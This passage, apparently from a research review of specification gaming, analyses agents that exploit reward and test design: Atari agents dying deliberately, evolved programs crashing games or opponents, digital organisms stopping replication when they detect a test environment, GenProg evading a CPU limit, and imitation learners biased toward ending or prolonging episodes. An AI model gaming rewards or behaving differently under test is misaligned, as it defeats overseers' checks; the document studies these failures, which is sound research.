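Whether the agent gains from the exploit also depends on whether the experimenter ends the training episode at every lost life. Bellemare and colleagues trace this practice to the 2015 paper on DQN, the first widely known program to learn many Atari games from the screen. The game need not restart when the episode ends. In Space Invaders, Saunders and colleagues ended the episode at each lost life but reset the game only when all lives were lost. They list no such rule for their Road Runner agent.

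If a lost life counts as terminal, dying in the illustrative example has a value of 0 at every skill level, while playing on has a value of 368 even for the low-skill agent, so the agent no longer gains by dying on purpose. The same is true in any game whose rewards are never negative, provided that the death itself earns no points.

The rule makes the learner overestimate the immediate loss from dying, which resembles the hidden collision penalty in the racing experiments. If the middling agent is at the start of level 2 with a life to spare, and losing a life returns it to the same spot after 20 steps, dying lowers its discounted value from 800 to 654. The loss is 146, but under the terminal rule the agent counts it as 800. It would therefore turn down a 300-point bonus that required a death, although taking the bonus would raise its discounted return.

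However, the rule is an improvement if the goal is a high final score. The lost life would eventually have earned 8,000 points, so a penalty of 800 is closer to its real value than a penalty of 146. Discounting makes the penalty for losing a life too small, and treating each death as the end of an episode partly corrects for this. This may be one reason Bellemare and colleagues found that the rule helped agents reach high scores in some games.

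They also found the rule harmful in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores rooms full of traps and points are rare. After 200 million frames, their exploring agent averaged 142.5 points with the rule and 1,127 without it. The best score was 500 with the rule and 3,600 without it. In both cases, the game sometimes ignored the agent's latest action and repeated the previous one. The researchers consider the harm unsurprising because losing a life in most games is very different from starting again.

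The size of the difference is uncertain. The appendix reports 142.5 with the rule, but the paper's main results give the same figure for the same agent and game, and the researchers say they obtained those results without the rule. When the game always carried out the agent's chosen action, the appendix gives 273.7 both with and without the rule. At least one of these numbers is probably a copying error. Bellemare and colleagues rightly call the observation anecdotal.

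### A penalty that should have been large enough

An experimenter can also penalise deaths instead of changing what counts as an ending. Saunders and colleagues did this in Road Runner as a comparison for a different method. Their agent could still die, but it received a negative reward whenever it lost a life on level 1. They made the penalty 15,000 points larger than the best score that agents reached without any intervention. No replay could make up for that loss, so, as they point out, dying for later reward would never be rational.

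The agent with the penalty died on level 1 much less often than agents without it, which died there more than ten thousand times in training. But its death rate didn't appear to be heading towards zero. Since dying was no longer the best move, the remaining deaths happened because the agent had failed to learn to avoid them.

The researchers suggest *catastrophic forgetting* as an explanation, in which a neural network loses something it had learned while it trains on other things. Once an agent stops dying, it no longer receives the penalty, so its recent experience includes no examples of it. Further training may then slowly erase what the agent learned until it makes the mistake again.

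They tested this only in Pong, where they had declared the bottom of the screen off limits. After training, they measured how often the agent tried to enter that area, with learning switched on or off and with two ways of choosing actions.

| How the agent chooses | Attempts per episode, still learning | Attempts per episode, learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, according to its policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
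| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Switching learning off lowered the rate in both rows. Always taking the most probable action while the agent was still learning made the attempts more frequent, which suggests that random choice was not the main problem. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, its probability of making a forbidden move continued to vary between one in a billion and 0.3. This is good evidence of forgetting in Pong.

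Road Runner may be different. According to the caption on the researchers' graph, the agent gets stuck at random times with a policy that makes it die quickly. Forgetting could start such a phase but doesn't easily explain why the phase lasts, since every death brings the penalty back into the agent's recent experience.

In Road Runner, the death itself carries the penalty, so dying sooner only brings the loss forward and gives up birdseed as well. The agent therefore isn't escaping a living penalty either, unlike the one in the corridor, which walked into the pit to do so. Another possible cause is the size of the penalty. In a note about Space Invaders, Saunders and colleagues warn that deep reinforcement learning doesn't always work well with rewards far outside the usual range. They ran no test in Road Runner to decide between these explanations.

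In the paper's main method, a human and later a trained classifier blocked dangerous actions. This cut deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame but did not eliminate them.

### Q*bert and a death that pays for itself

In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing their colours, while enemies give chase. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) describes an agent that scored some points in the ordinary way and then stopped making progress on the level. It waited at the edge until an enemy was right beside it, then jumped off. The enemy followed and died too. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra one, and the agent kept repeating the cycle.

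The Road Runner agent benefits from where it resumes play after dying, so its gain comes later and depends on how well it would have played level 2. The Q*bert agent earns points directly for killing the enemy. Those points arrive so soon that discounting hardly reduces them, and the extra life lets the agent repeat the exploit without limit. This is the case in the earlier formula where R is at least as large as T.

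The researchers used an *evolution strategy* rather than reinforcement learning in the usual sense. An evolution strategy makes many slightly altered copies of a neural network, lets each play an episode and compares their total scores. In each round, the researchers tested 798 copies and moved the network towards a weighted average of the best 50. The method has no discount factor and doesn't estimate the value of individual states, so a death matters only through its effect on the final score.

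Two choices by Chrabaszcz and colleagues made the loop easier to find. They let each episode run through all the agent's lives because they wanted to allow strategies that span several lives. If the episode had ended at the first death, the agent could have collected the points for one enemy at most, and the extra life would have been worthless. They also kept the game's rewards at full size. In experiments with an algorithm called A3C, Bellemare and colleagues limited each reward to between −1 and 1, which makes killing an enemy worth no more than any other event that earns at least a point. Chrabaszcz and colleagues note that the full-size rewards draw their agents towards high-paying events, sometimes at the expense of the game's main objective.

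Episodes in the experiment stopped after 25,000 steps, about 28 minutes of play at four frames per step, so the loop could not run forever, although *Specification Gaming Examples* describes it as infinite. Within that limit, the loop was almost certainly not the best policy available. Another Q*bert agent from the same experiments found a bug in which the platforms blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million, though it did this in only 8 of 30 test games.

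The paper gives no separate score for the loop and doesn't identify the training run that produced it. The three longest Q*bert runs in the main comparison averaged 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137 points. The first average must come from the agent that exploited the bug, since eight of 30 scores near a million would give about that average. If the loop came from either of the other runs, it earned far less than the person who played for Hester and colleagues, whose Q*bert scores ranged from 80,700 to 99,450. The researchers published a video of the loop, so there is better evidence that it occurred than of how much it scored.

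In the same experiments, agents also died without gaining anything. In Seaquest, a submarine game, most agents dived to the bottom, fired left and right, and soon died because they didn't detect that they were running out of oxygen. In Alien, an agent picked up an item that made it invincible and went to where the enemies appeared, but couldn't detect when the effect had worn off. A high death count alone therefore doesn't show that an agent is dying on purpose. The death has to gain points or lead to a better position, as it does in Q*bert and Road Runner.

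### Later agents in both games

The agents that Hester and colleagues trained on Q*bert averaged about 21,000 to 22,000 points, roughly a fifth of the person's best score, so they had not found anything like the million-point bug. Their training also made them less likely to favour the loop, because it replaced each reward r with the logarithm of 1 + r. Rewards of 10 and 1,000 become about 2.4 and 6.9, so one large reward no longer outweighs several small ones.

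Atari agents have since improved greatly. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, credit work from 2020 with superhuman performance in every game of the standard set, including Road Runner and Q*bert. The better agents may have given up the exploit, because an agent that plays level 2 well has little reason to replay level 1. But their scores don't show whether they did, since an agent using the exploit could already reach a superhuman score in Road Runner in 2017.

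Scores can mislead in other ways too. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) describes an agent that played Asterix almost perfectly but got erratic scores. The software subtracted a million points each time the score reached a million, so a weaker agent could appear better.

Blüml and colleagues test whether trained agents can still play a game when its memory is altered as it runs, usually to make the game easier. In Pong, for example, they hold the opponent still while the ball is travelling towards the agent. Across 17 games, every type of agent they tested did worse on the altered versions, though one type, IMPALA, still scored above the human level on average. They infer that the agents had learned shortcuts that happened to work in the original games.

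The same technique could show whether a strong Road Runner agent still relies on replays. An experimenter could alter the game so that a death on level 1 sends the player on to level 2 instead of back along the road. An agent that still relied on replays would keep dying at the usual moment and score much less, while the score of one that didn't would drop only a little.

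## Programs that crash the game or refuse to play on

An Atari agent that dies on purpose still has a score that can be compared with others. A match between two programs, however, can stop without a winner, so the organisers need a rule for unfinished games. Under some rules, a program does better by stopping the match than by playing it out.

### Selection instead of reward

The players in the oldest of these cases were evolved with a *genetic algorithm*, which starts with a population of random candidates, removes the weaker ones, and refills the population with altered combinations of the survivors. Candidates are usually selected using a *fitness function*, which gives each one a score. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) compares this to horse breeding and gives the example of a walking robot, where the experimenter measures how far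 the robot walks under each controller before it falls and breeds from the controllers that took it farthest.

Unlike a reinforcement learner, an evolved player typically receives no reward during a game and follows the same rule throughout. The next generation depends only on which players are still in the population when breeding begins, so a habit can spread without earning any reward if the players that have it are removed less often.

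### Crashing a strategy game

In *Using Genetically Optimized Artificial Intelligence to improve Gameplaying Fun for Strategical Games*, Salge, Lipski and colleagues (2008) used evolved players to look for flaws in Rise of Atlantis, a turn-based strategy game they were developing. They built three kinds of player. In the simplest, each unit acted on motivations such as hunger, fear and loneliness, and the player's genes set the weight of each motivation.

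They had no formula for fitness, so they let the players compete. They started with 128 random players, paired them at random and deleted the loser of each match. When 32 were left, they bred new players, each with about one mutation, from random pairs of survivors. They stopped after roughly 24 hours of computing.

Several players developed ways to crash the game. Salge and colleagues explain that a player was more likely to be "killed" if it lost the game, so being able to crash it was an advantage. They don't state how they scored a crashed game, but their explanation makes sense if a crash deleted neither player.

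Under that rule, crashing greatly improves a player's chance of survival. An average player, which wins half its games, has a 25% chance of surviving the cut from 128 players to 32. A player that loses every game survives only if the random draw never picks it, which happens about 6% of the time. If that player crashed half its games, its chance would rise to about 24%, and if it crashed all of them, it would always survive.

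Crashing would help strong players too, because a win brings only survival, which a crash also ensures. Even a player that wins 90% of its games would be safer crashing all of them. But crashing could not take over completely, because if no game ever finished, no player would be deleted and the population would never shrink to 32.

Salge and colleagues describe one crash in detail:

1. A player leaves one of its heroes without food until the hero is close to death, which makes the hero less efficient at everything.
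2. The hero hires troops in a settlement. The game calculates their number from the hero's efficiency, and the result can be a troop of zero people.
3. When the troop loses a person, its count goes from 0 to −1. The game removes a troop only when the count reaches exactly zero, so this one stays.
4. The "zombie" troop can't die, and the game crashes when it tries to simulate a battle involving it.

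Human testers would have been unlikely to find this, because they instinctively avoid starving their own heroes.

The zombie troops also produced food and gold every turn. A player with these free, indestructible workers might have won more of the games that did finish, so selection could have favoured the bug for its income, with the crash as a side effect. Salge and colleagues could have tested this by removing the income and keeping the crash, but they report no such test. They also don't report how many players crashed games or how often.

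The experiment is published, and the mechanism is specific enough that the bug is hard to doubt. The claim that selection favoured crashing is plausible, but only one sentence of reasoning supports it.

The opponent lost nothing if a crash left both players in the population. The experimenters lost computing time, but they were looking for bugs and counted the crashes as a success. They don't describe a fix for the zombie troops, but they do describe one for another exploit, in which players hired ever more troops to harvest grain and sold the grain at a price that could never fall below one gold piece. When the experimenters changed that minimum price, the strategy disappeared.

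### Halting to pass a test

Lehman and colleagues collected a case in which programs survived by halting during a test. Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, from evolving faster replication. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and eliminated the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while, then began to rise again.

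The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. They passed the test because a replication rate of zero was no faster than the parent's. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. Certain tasks sped up the organisms' replication, and they evolved to perform these tasks only some of the time. An organism that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing. Ofria solved the problem by tracking replication along each line of descent in the normal environment and eliminating any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors.

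GenProg, a program-repair system, also exploited a test that set an upper limit. Its users limited how much processor time a candidate program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none.

### When stopping beats playing on

As with the parked car and the paused Tetris game, stopping is the better choice when its value is higher than the expected value of continuing. If a win is worth 1, a loss is worth 0 and the game can't end in a draw, the expected value of continuing is the player's chance of winning from the current position. The table makes this comparison for some possible rules for a two-player match.

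| Rule for an unfinished game | Worth to the player who stops it | Worth to the opponent | Stopping pays when the chance of winning is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither player is deleted | 1 | 1 | below 100% |
| The game counts as a draw | 0.5 | 0.5 | below 50% |
| The players start again | its chance at the start | the opponent's chance at the start | lower than at the start |
| A program that crashes loses, and the player's own program crashes | 0 | 1 | never |
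| A program that crashes loses, and the opponent's program crashes | 1 | 0 | below 100% |

The top row shows the rule that Salge and colleagues appear to have used. Under that rule, a crash is worth as much as a win only because their contest rewarded nothing beyond survival. In a league that awarded points for wins, a crash that earned no points would be no better than a loss.

Restarting the game favors a player who can choose when to stop. A player with an even chance of winning at the start could crash every game that was going badly and finish only the ones going well.

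The last two rows show the same rule, that a program loses if it crashes. This rule removes a player's incentive to crash its own program but creates an incentive to crash the opponent's.

### A move too far away to store

That incentive produced the winning strategy in a 1997 student contest. According to Lehman and colleagues, Risto Miikkulainen's graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin ended with a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. Most students submitted programs that searched ahead through possible moves. One entry was an evolved neural network that took in the board and produced the coordinates of its next move.

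The network's output units used an exponential function to cover a wide range of coordinates, which also allowed moves extremely far from the centre. The network evolved to make such a move right away, and this won many games. The opposing programs enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

The exponential function easily produces such moves. If the function is eˣ, an output of 3 gives a coordinate of about 20, and an output of 10 gives about 22,000. A program that stores every square between the origin and a move at (22,000, 22,000) must store about 484 million squares. At one byte each, they take up 484 megabytes, far more memory than an ordinary desktop computer had in 1997.

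The players that crashed Rise of Atlantis avoided losing, whereas the network won, because its opponent's crash counted as a defeat. The tournament's forfeit rule would not have solved the problem in Rise of Atlantis. The zombie bug was in the game's own rule-processing code, which both players shared, so neither player's program had crashed and there would have been nobody to penalise.

On an infinite board, every empty square is a legal move, though Lehman and colleagues describe the distant moves as "non-existent" and *Specification Gaming Examples* calls them invalid. If the moves were legal, the network was exploiting a weakness in the other programs, which is arguably fair play in a programming contest. It gamed the specification only in that the class had presumably meant to reward skill at tic-tac-toe.

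The network's first move was a certain win against a program that stored the whole board, so no strategy could do better, but it would have wasted a turn against a program that stored only the occupied squares. The strategy's success therefore depended on the opponents, and the account has no record of which ones the network faced while it was evolving.

The evidence is an anecdote, though a fairly good one. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for first-hand accounts, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, with the contributors, including Miikkulainen, as co-authors. But the account appeared 21 years after the class and includes no match results or record of later changes to the rules or the programs.

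### Passing in Go

A Go player who doesn't want to place a stone can pass, and two passes in a row end the game. AlphaGo is the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. *Specification Gaming Examples* lists a reimplementation of it that "learns to pass forever if passing is an allowed move". The entry, which was submitted anonymously, cites a 2018 talk by the programmer Xuanyi Chew, *A Funny Thing Happened On The Way to Reimplementing AlphaGo in Go*, about a project to rebuild AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero in the programming language Go.

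This has the weakest evidence of the three main cases. The entry doesn't give the board size, the scoring rule or the number of runs, and Chew's abstract for the talk doesn't mention passing. The project's code and documentation offer only hints that a trained program passed forever. The sample settings in Gorgonia's *agogo* (2018), the project's repository, include one named "DontPreferPass", and players can't pass in another of the project's games, according to its documentation, *komi* (2021).

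The wording is also ambiguous. If the program followed the usual rule that two passes end the game, "forever" could only mean that it passed in every game. Without that rule, the players could pass without end, and the result would depend on how the code scored a game that never finished.

Go's usual rules do allow a player to win by passing early, and better-documented programs have lost this way. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a version of Tromp-Taylor, a common computer ruleset. After two passes, each player scores for the territory they hold at that moment, and White gets a bonus called *komi*, here 6.5 points, to make up for Black's first move.

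If both players pass on an empty board, White wins by 6.5 to 0. If Black places one stone and both players then pass, Black wins by 361 to 6.5 on a full-size board, because the empty area borders only Black's stone. A program that always passes therefore loses to an opponent that places one stone and then passes. Passing helps a program only if its opponent passes in reply while the program is ahead on score.

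Leela Zero, a public attempt to reproduce the self-taught program AlphaGo Zero, seems to have learned to pass early because of its own mistakes. In *AI komi*, a discussion on a Go forum, a user called lightvector recalls that Black would sometimes pass by accident early in training, and White would pass in reply and win. White then learned to pass early in the game and whenever it was ahead in stones, since Black might pass too and lose. After Black stopped making this mistake, White kept passing and losing its advantage until it learned not to.

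An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose White has a 50% chance of winning if it plays on. If White passes, it wins at once when Black also passes, but has only a 45% chance when Black places a stone. Passing is better for White if Black passes in reply more than about 9% of the time. In *self-play*, where a program trains against itself, this habit can improve a player's results for as long as the other side keeps making the mistake.

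Lightvector, who publishes the Go program KataGo under that username, warns that the story "might not quite be right", so it is weaker evidence than a measured experiment. *Minigo* is another open reimplementation of AlphaGo's methods. According to its log, *Results*, its first run in November 2017 was hardcoded not to pass early in the game, probably before move 20. The log contains no explanation for this restriction.

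Wang and colleagues trained an opponent to beat KataGo, and their website *Adversarial policies in Go* describes how early versions exploited KataGo's passing. The attacker secured a small corner and scattered weak stones through the much larger area that KataGo controlled. KataGo could easily have captured most of those stones, but it passed first. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game. The attacker got points for its corner, while KataGo got none for the area that still contained the attacker's stones.

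The attacker won 99% of its games against a version of KataGo that chose moves without searching ahead, although that version plays at the level of a top-100 European professional. It still won 87.8% when KataGo searched very little, but somewhat more search stopped the attack. Unlike the players that crashed Rise of Atlantis, the attacker could stop the game only by leading KataGo into passing first.

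Wang and colleagues then added a defence they call pass-hardening to the version of KataGo used for training, so that attackers couldn't get stuck on this exploit. Attackers trained against this version found a different strategy that also worked when KataGo searched extensively.

### Ending or stalling a game already lost

Some software interfaces specify the score for an interrupted game. In the Farama Foundation's version of Go for training several agents together, the winner gets 1 and the loser −1, but an illegal move ends the game with −1 for the offender and 0 for the opponent. A player that is certain to lose therefore gets −1 whether it finishes the game or makes an illegal move, but the illegal move denies the opponent a point, which could matter in a league that ranks players by their relative scores.

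Two-player Atari games have a similar problem with stalling. In *Tennis*, a player gains 1 for each point won and loses 1 for each point lost. Without a time limit, a player that expects to lose more points than it wins could refuse to serve and score 0 for the rest of the game. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation, a player that doesn't serve within three seconds loses 1 and the timer restarts. The foundation's version of *Pong* has the same rule with a two-second limit. Both pages explain that the rule prevents indefinite stalling, but neither reports an agent that stalled this way.

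Under the Tennis rule, a player that refuses to serve for a minute loses 20 points. Even a player that loses every rally does better by serving, as long as each point takes more than three seconds. According to the documentation, a drawback of the rule is that the game is no longer purely zero-sum. The stalling player loses 1 point and the opponent gains nothing, so a training method that assumes one player's loss is always the other's gain will assign the wrong value to a delay.

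## Imitation learners that end episodes early or never end them

Learnfun derived its objective from a recording of Murphy's play, and pausing scored better than losing under that objective. Imitation learning also starts from recordings of an expert, called demonstrations, and some methods convert them into a reward for a reinforcement learner. In one widely used family of these methods, the reward formula itself can favour ending an episode, or never ending it, regardless of the demonstrations.

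### A reward made from a classifier

*Adversarial imitation learning* trains an agent alongside a classifier called the *discriminator*. The discriminator takes a state and an action and estimates the probability, D, that the pair came from the expert and not from the agent. Training repeats three steps:

1. The agent plays some episodes with its current policy.
2. The discriminator trains on pairs from those episodes and pairs from the demonstrations.
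3. A formula turns D into a reward for each of the agent's pairs, and the agent learns from these rewards in the usual way.

The agent gets more reward for actions that the discriminator misclassifies as the expert's. If the agent imitates the expert perfectly, the discriminator can do no better than chance, and its output D is 0.5 everywhere. The best-known version is Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning, or GAIL, which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016.

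With D defined this way, a value near 1 means an action looks like the expert's. Some papers label the agent 1 and the expert 0 instead, which swaps D and 1 − D in every formula. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) mixes the two conventions. Its training objective raises D for the agent's pairs, but its rewards make sense only if a high D means the expert.

Researchers commonly use one of three formulas for the reward.

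| D | Positive reward, −log(1 − D) | Negative reward, log D | Neutral reward, log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |

All three rewards rise with D, so each is higher for whichever of two actions looks more like the expert's. They differ in whether an action adds to the total reward or subtracts from it. Because D and 1 − D both lie between 0 and 1, neither logarithm can exceed 0, so the positive reward is never below 0 and the negative reward is never above it.

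Because an ending is worth 0, continuing under the positive reward is always at least as good as ending, which gives survival bias. Under the negative reward, continuing is never better than ending, which gives termination bias. Neither bias depends on what the expert did. Even a perfect imitator, with D at 0.5, gets a living reward of 0.69 from one formula and a living penalty of 0.69 from the other.

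### Why a wasted move costs nothing

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate survival bias with a three-state example. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, which ends the episode. A slower agent moves from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, to state 2 again and then to the goal.

The best possible discriminator compares how often each move occurs in the two sets of data. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of the expert's moves and half of the agent's, so D is 1/2. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's moves but only a quarter of the agent's, so D is 2/3. The expert never goes back from 2 to 1, so D is 0 for that move.

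Under the positive reward, these moves earn 0.69, 1.10 and 0. At γ = 0.99, the expert's route returns 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10, or about 1.78, while the dawdling route returns about 2.44. The discriminator identified the wasted move perfectly, but the lowest reward it could assign was 0, so going back only delays the agent briefly and lets it earn 0.69 a second time. With these rewards, the expert's route returns more only if γ is below about 0.73.

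Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, extend the argument to routes of any length. They assume a perfect discriminator that gives R for the expert's action in each state and 0 for any other. One step from the goal, the agent can finish and collect R, or alternate forever between a wrong action and a right one, which returns γR + γ³R + … = γR/(1 − γ²). This is at least R whenever γ is 0.618 or more, so never finishing is optimal under this reward. At γ = 0.99, alternating returns nearly 50 times R.

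### A hopper without demonstrations and an arm with 600

Kostrikov and colleagues also tested how well an agent could do from the sign of the reward alone. They trained a simulated one-legged hopper with the positive reward but fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every pair, so the agent received 0.69 at every step and no information about the expert. It still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score, and did better than behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy the demonstrated actions.

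The standard version of this task gives a bonus of 1 for each step the hopper stays up, for at most 1,000 steps, so staying up could account for almost the whole score. An experimenter who saw only the score might have concluded that the discriminator had taught the agent something.

The same positive reward failed on tasks that the agent should finish quickly. People wearing virtual-reality headsets controlled a simulated robot arm that had to reach one of three blocks as fast as possible or push one block next to another. An agent given 600 of these demonstrations and the positive reward completely failed to reproduce the behaviour. An agent trained with Kostrikov and colleagues' own method, which also learns a reward for the end of an episode, learned the tasks quickly despite the noisy demonstrations.

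### Learning what the ending is worth

Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC) treats the end of an episode as a move into an absorbing state, which the discriminator receives as input. Each state includes an extra number that is 1 for the absorbing state and 0 for all others. Whenever an episode reaches a terminal state, the program adds a transition from the absorbing state to itself to both the expert's and the agent's data. The discriminator then scores this transition as it would any other state-action pair.

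If the agent earns a reward of rₐ at every step in the absorbing state, ending the episode adds γrₐ/(1 − γ) to the last action's own reward. At γ = 0.99 that is 99 times rₐ, so even a small learned reward has a large effect on the value of ending the episode.

Suppose the expert always reaches the goal and the agent always wanders until the time limit. Only the expert's data then contain the absorbing state, so D is high in that state. At D = 0.9, the neutral reward is 2.2 per step and ending is worth about 218, which encourages the agent to reach the goal. If instead the expert hops until the time limit while the agent keeps falling, only the agent's data contain the absorbing state. D might then be 0.1, making ending worth about −218. The same formula encourages ending in the first task and discourages it in the second because the value of ending depends on the demonstrations.

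The incentive weakens as the agent comes to end episodes as often as the expert does. D then approaches 0.5, and the neutral reward for the absorbing state approaches 0.

Kostrikov and colleagues tried adding the formula for the ending directly to the last reward, but this was much less stable than letting the agent estimate the value step by step. Jena and colleagues also point out that experimenters have to change the data that the environment returns, which may be impossible if they can't modify the software or if the environment is in the real world.

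### When some endings are wrong

Jena and colleagues mainly object that every ending leads to the same absorbing state. If the expert always leaves by the right door, the discriminator learns that having left is expert-like, so an agent that leaves by the wrong door also benefits. Only the last action before the ending distinguishes the two doors.

A calculation with invented numbers shows when this matters. Suppose D is 0.8 in the absorbing state, so that ending the episode is worth about 137. Opening the wrong door has D = 0.01, which gives a neutral reward of −4.6, and ordinary expert-like moves have D = 0.5, which gives 0. If the wrong door is one move away, opening it is worth about 133 in total. Discounting takes about 1% off the 137 for each extra move, so the right door is worth more only if it is at most four moves away.

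Jena and colleagues tested this objection on five small grid tasks. In Empty and DoorKey, the episode ends only at the goal or at the time limit. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts. In RedBlueDoors, the agent should open the red door and then the blue one, but opening the blue door ends the episode even if the red one is still closed. In DistShift, the agent has to reach a goal and avoid lava, and touching either ends the episode.

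The expert was a trained agent that supplied 1,000 episodes of about ten steps each. The researchers trained each method with three random seeds and recorded 20 episodes per seed. The table gives the share of episodes in which the agent completed the task.

| Method | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reward | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative reward | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
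| Negative reward, D fixed at 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.65 |
| DAC | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Neutral reward | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

With the positive reward, episodes always ran to the time limit. This is clear evidence of survival bias, since the same agent learned the tasks under the other reward formulas.

The row with D fixed at 0.5 isolates termination bias, because the agent loses 0.69 at every step and learns nothing from the expert. In Empty it succeeds every time, since only reaching the goal ends the episode early. In RedBlueDoors it never succeeds, as one would expect of an agent that goes straight for the blue door. The researchers explain that in GoToDoor it opens the nearest door, which is red a quarter of the time. They report the success rate there as 0.25 in the text but 0.38 in the table.

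A trained discriminator reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Suppose stepping into lava has D = 0.01 and each step towards the goal has D = 0.5. Under the negative reward, stepping into lava one step away gives a return of −4.6, and reaching a goal n steps away gives −0.69n. Without discounting, the lava is therefore better once the goal is seven or more steps away, which is the same trade-off as in the textbook grid. Under the neutral reward, the steps towards the goal give zero reward, so the goal is better at any distance.

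The results for DAC support the objection only in part. Its success rate of 0.26 in GoToDoor is about what an agent would get by opening doors without regard to colour. But DAC also fell short in DoorKey, which has no wrong exit, so something else must have held it back there. Jena and colleagues suggest that DAC has more to learn because it must also find a reward for the episode's ending. They also wrote their own version of DAC, which learned only from fresh episodes, whereas the original reuses old experience.

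The neutral reward did modestly better than the negative one. Each task had 60 test episodes, so the difference between 0.97 and 0.93 in GoToDoor is about two episodes. The largest difference, in DistShift, is about seven episodes.

### How neutral the neutral reward is

Jena and colleagues argue that the neutral reward removes both biases. If a perfect discriminator gives R for the expert's action and −R for any other, an agent that alternates between wrong and right actions near the goal gets a return of −R/(1 + γ), which is always less than the R it would get for finishing.

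The proof assumes that each wrong action lets the agent repeat only one right action. In some tasks, a single wrong action could send the agent three steps back along the expert's route. The agent would then lose R for the wrong action and earn 3R for retracing the steps, a net gain of 2R per loop, so without discounting it would never finish. Equal and opposite rewards don't prevent this, but a real discriminator might, by penalising a move the expert never makes by much more than R.

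An earlier method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), had used the same formula, and Kostrikov and colleagues had already criticised it. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes a clumsy agent from an expert, so D is low and nearly every reward is negative. At D = 0.1 each step has a reward of −2.2, so an ending with a reward of −4.6 is better than three more steps of clumsy play. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents commonly learn to finish early for this reason, and they found that AIRL also needed a learned reward for the absorbing state.

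The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because their experiments used different tasks. Every task in the grid experiments has a goal that the agent should reach soon, so a mild early preference for ending the episode does little harm. The same preference is more dangerous for a robot that has to stay upright, but Jena and colleagues did not test that kind of task.

### A pair of tests that no constant reward can pass

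The untrained hopper scored well because its bias happened to suit the task. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for methods that learn from people, includes two tests designed to expose such luck. Both use the same three states. From state 0, every action leads to state 1. From state 1, the agent can return to state 0 or move to state 2, which ends the episode. Otherwise the episode stops after ten steps.

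Every reward is +1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−. An episode lasts two steps if the agent leaves as soon as possible and ten if it stays. A random agent leaves on half of its visits to state 1, so its episodes last two steps with probability 1/2, four with probability 1/4, and so on, for an average of 3.875 steps. The returns below count one reward per step. The scores use DERAIL's scale, on which the random agent gets 0 and the expert gets 1.

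| Policy | Return in EarlyTerm+ | Score | Return in EarlyTerm− | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave at once | 2 | −0.31 | −2 | 1 |
| Act at random | 3.875 | 0 | −3.875 | 0 |
| Never leave | 10 | 1 | −10 | −3.27 |

An imitation learner never receives these rewards, only demonstrations from an expert that stays in EarlyTerm+ and leaves in EarlyTerm−. A learner that ignores the demonstrations and gives itself 0.69 per step earns 6.9 by staying and 1.4 by leaving, so it stays in both tests. It matches the expert in EarlyTerm+ and does far worse than chance in EarlyTerm−. A learner that loses 0.69 per step leaves in both tests, with the opposite results. No learner with a constant reward passes both tests, so a method that does must have learned something from the expert.

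Freire and colleagues ran three public implementations of GAIL with 15 seeds each. Two of them matched the expert in EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random in EarlyTerm−. The third succeeded in EarlyTerm− and failed in EarlyTerm+. All three are called GAIL, so readers of a paper that gives only that name can't tell which way the method was biased. On a longer task in which episodes can end early, the choice of implementation could easily decide which method appears better.

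Freire and colleagues also tested a program that learns rewards from comparisons between short clips. In both tests, its results ranged from random to expert-level depending on the seed. Every clip had the same length and every step had the same reward, so all clips tied and the program learned nothing from comparing them. The agent kept the random reward its neural network started with, and its behaviour depended on the sign of that reward.

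### Praise that keeps an agent walking in circles

People can also supply rewards directly, by pressing one key for approval and another for disapproval while they watch an agent. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found that 45 of 46 people who had taught programs to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill gave more positive reward than negative. The 45 included eight people whose Tetris programs couldn't clear ten lines in a game.

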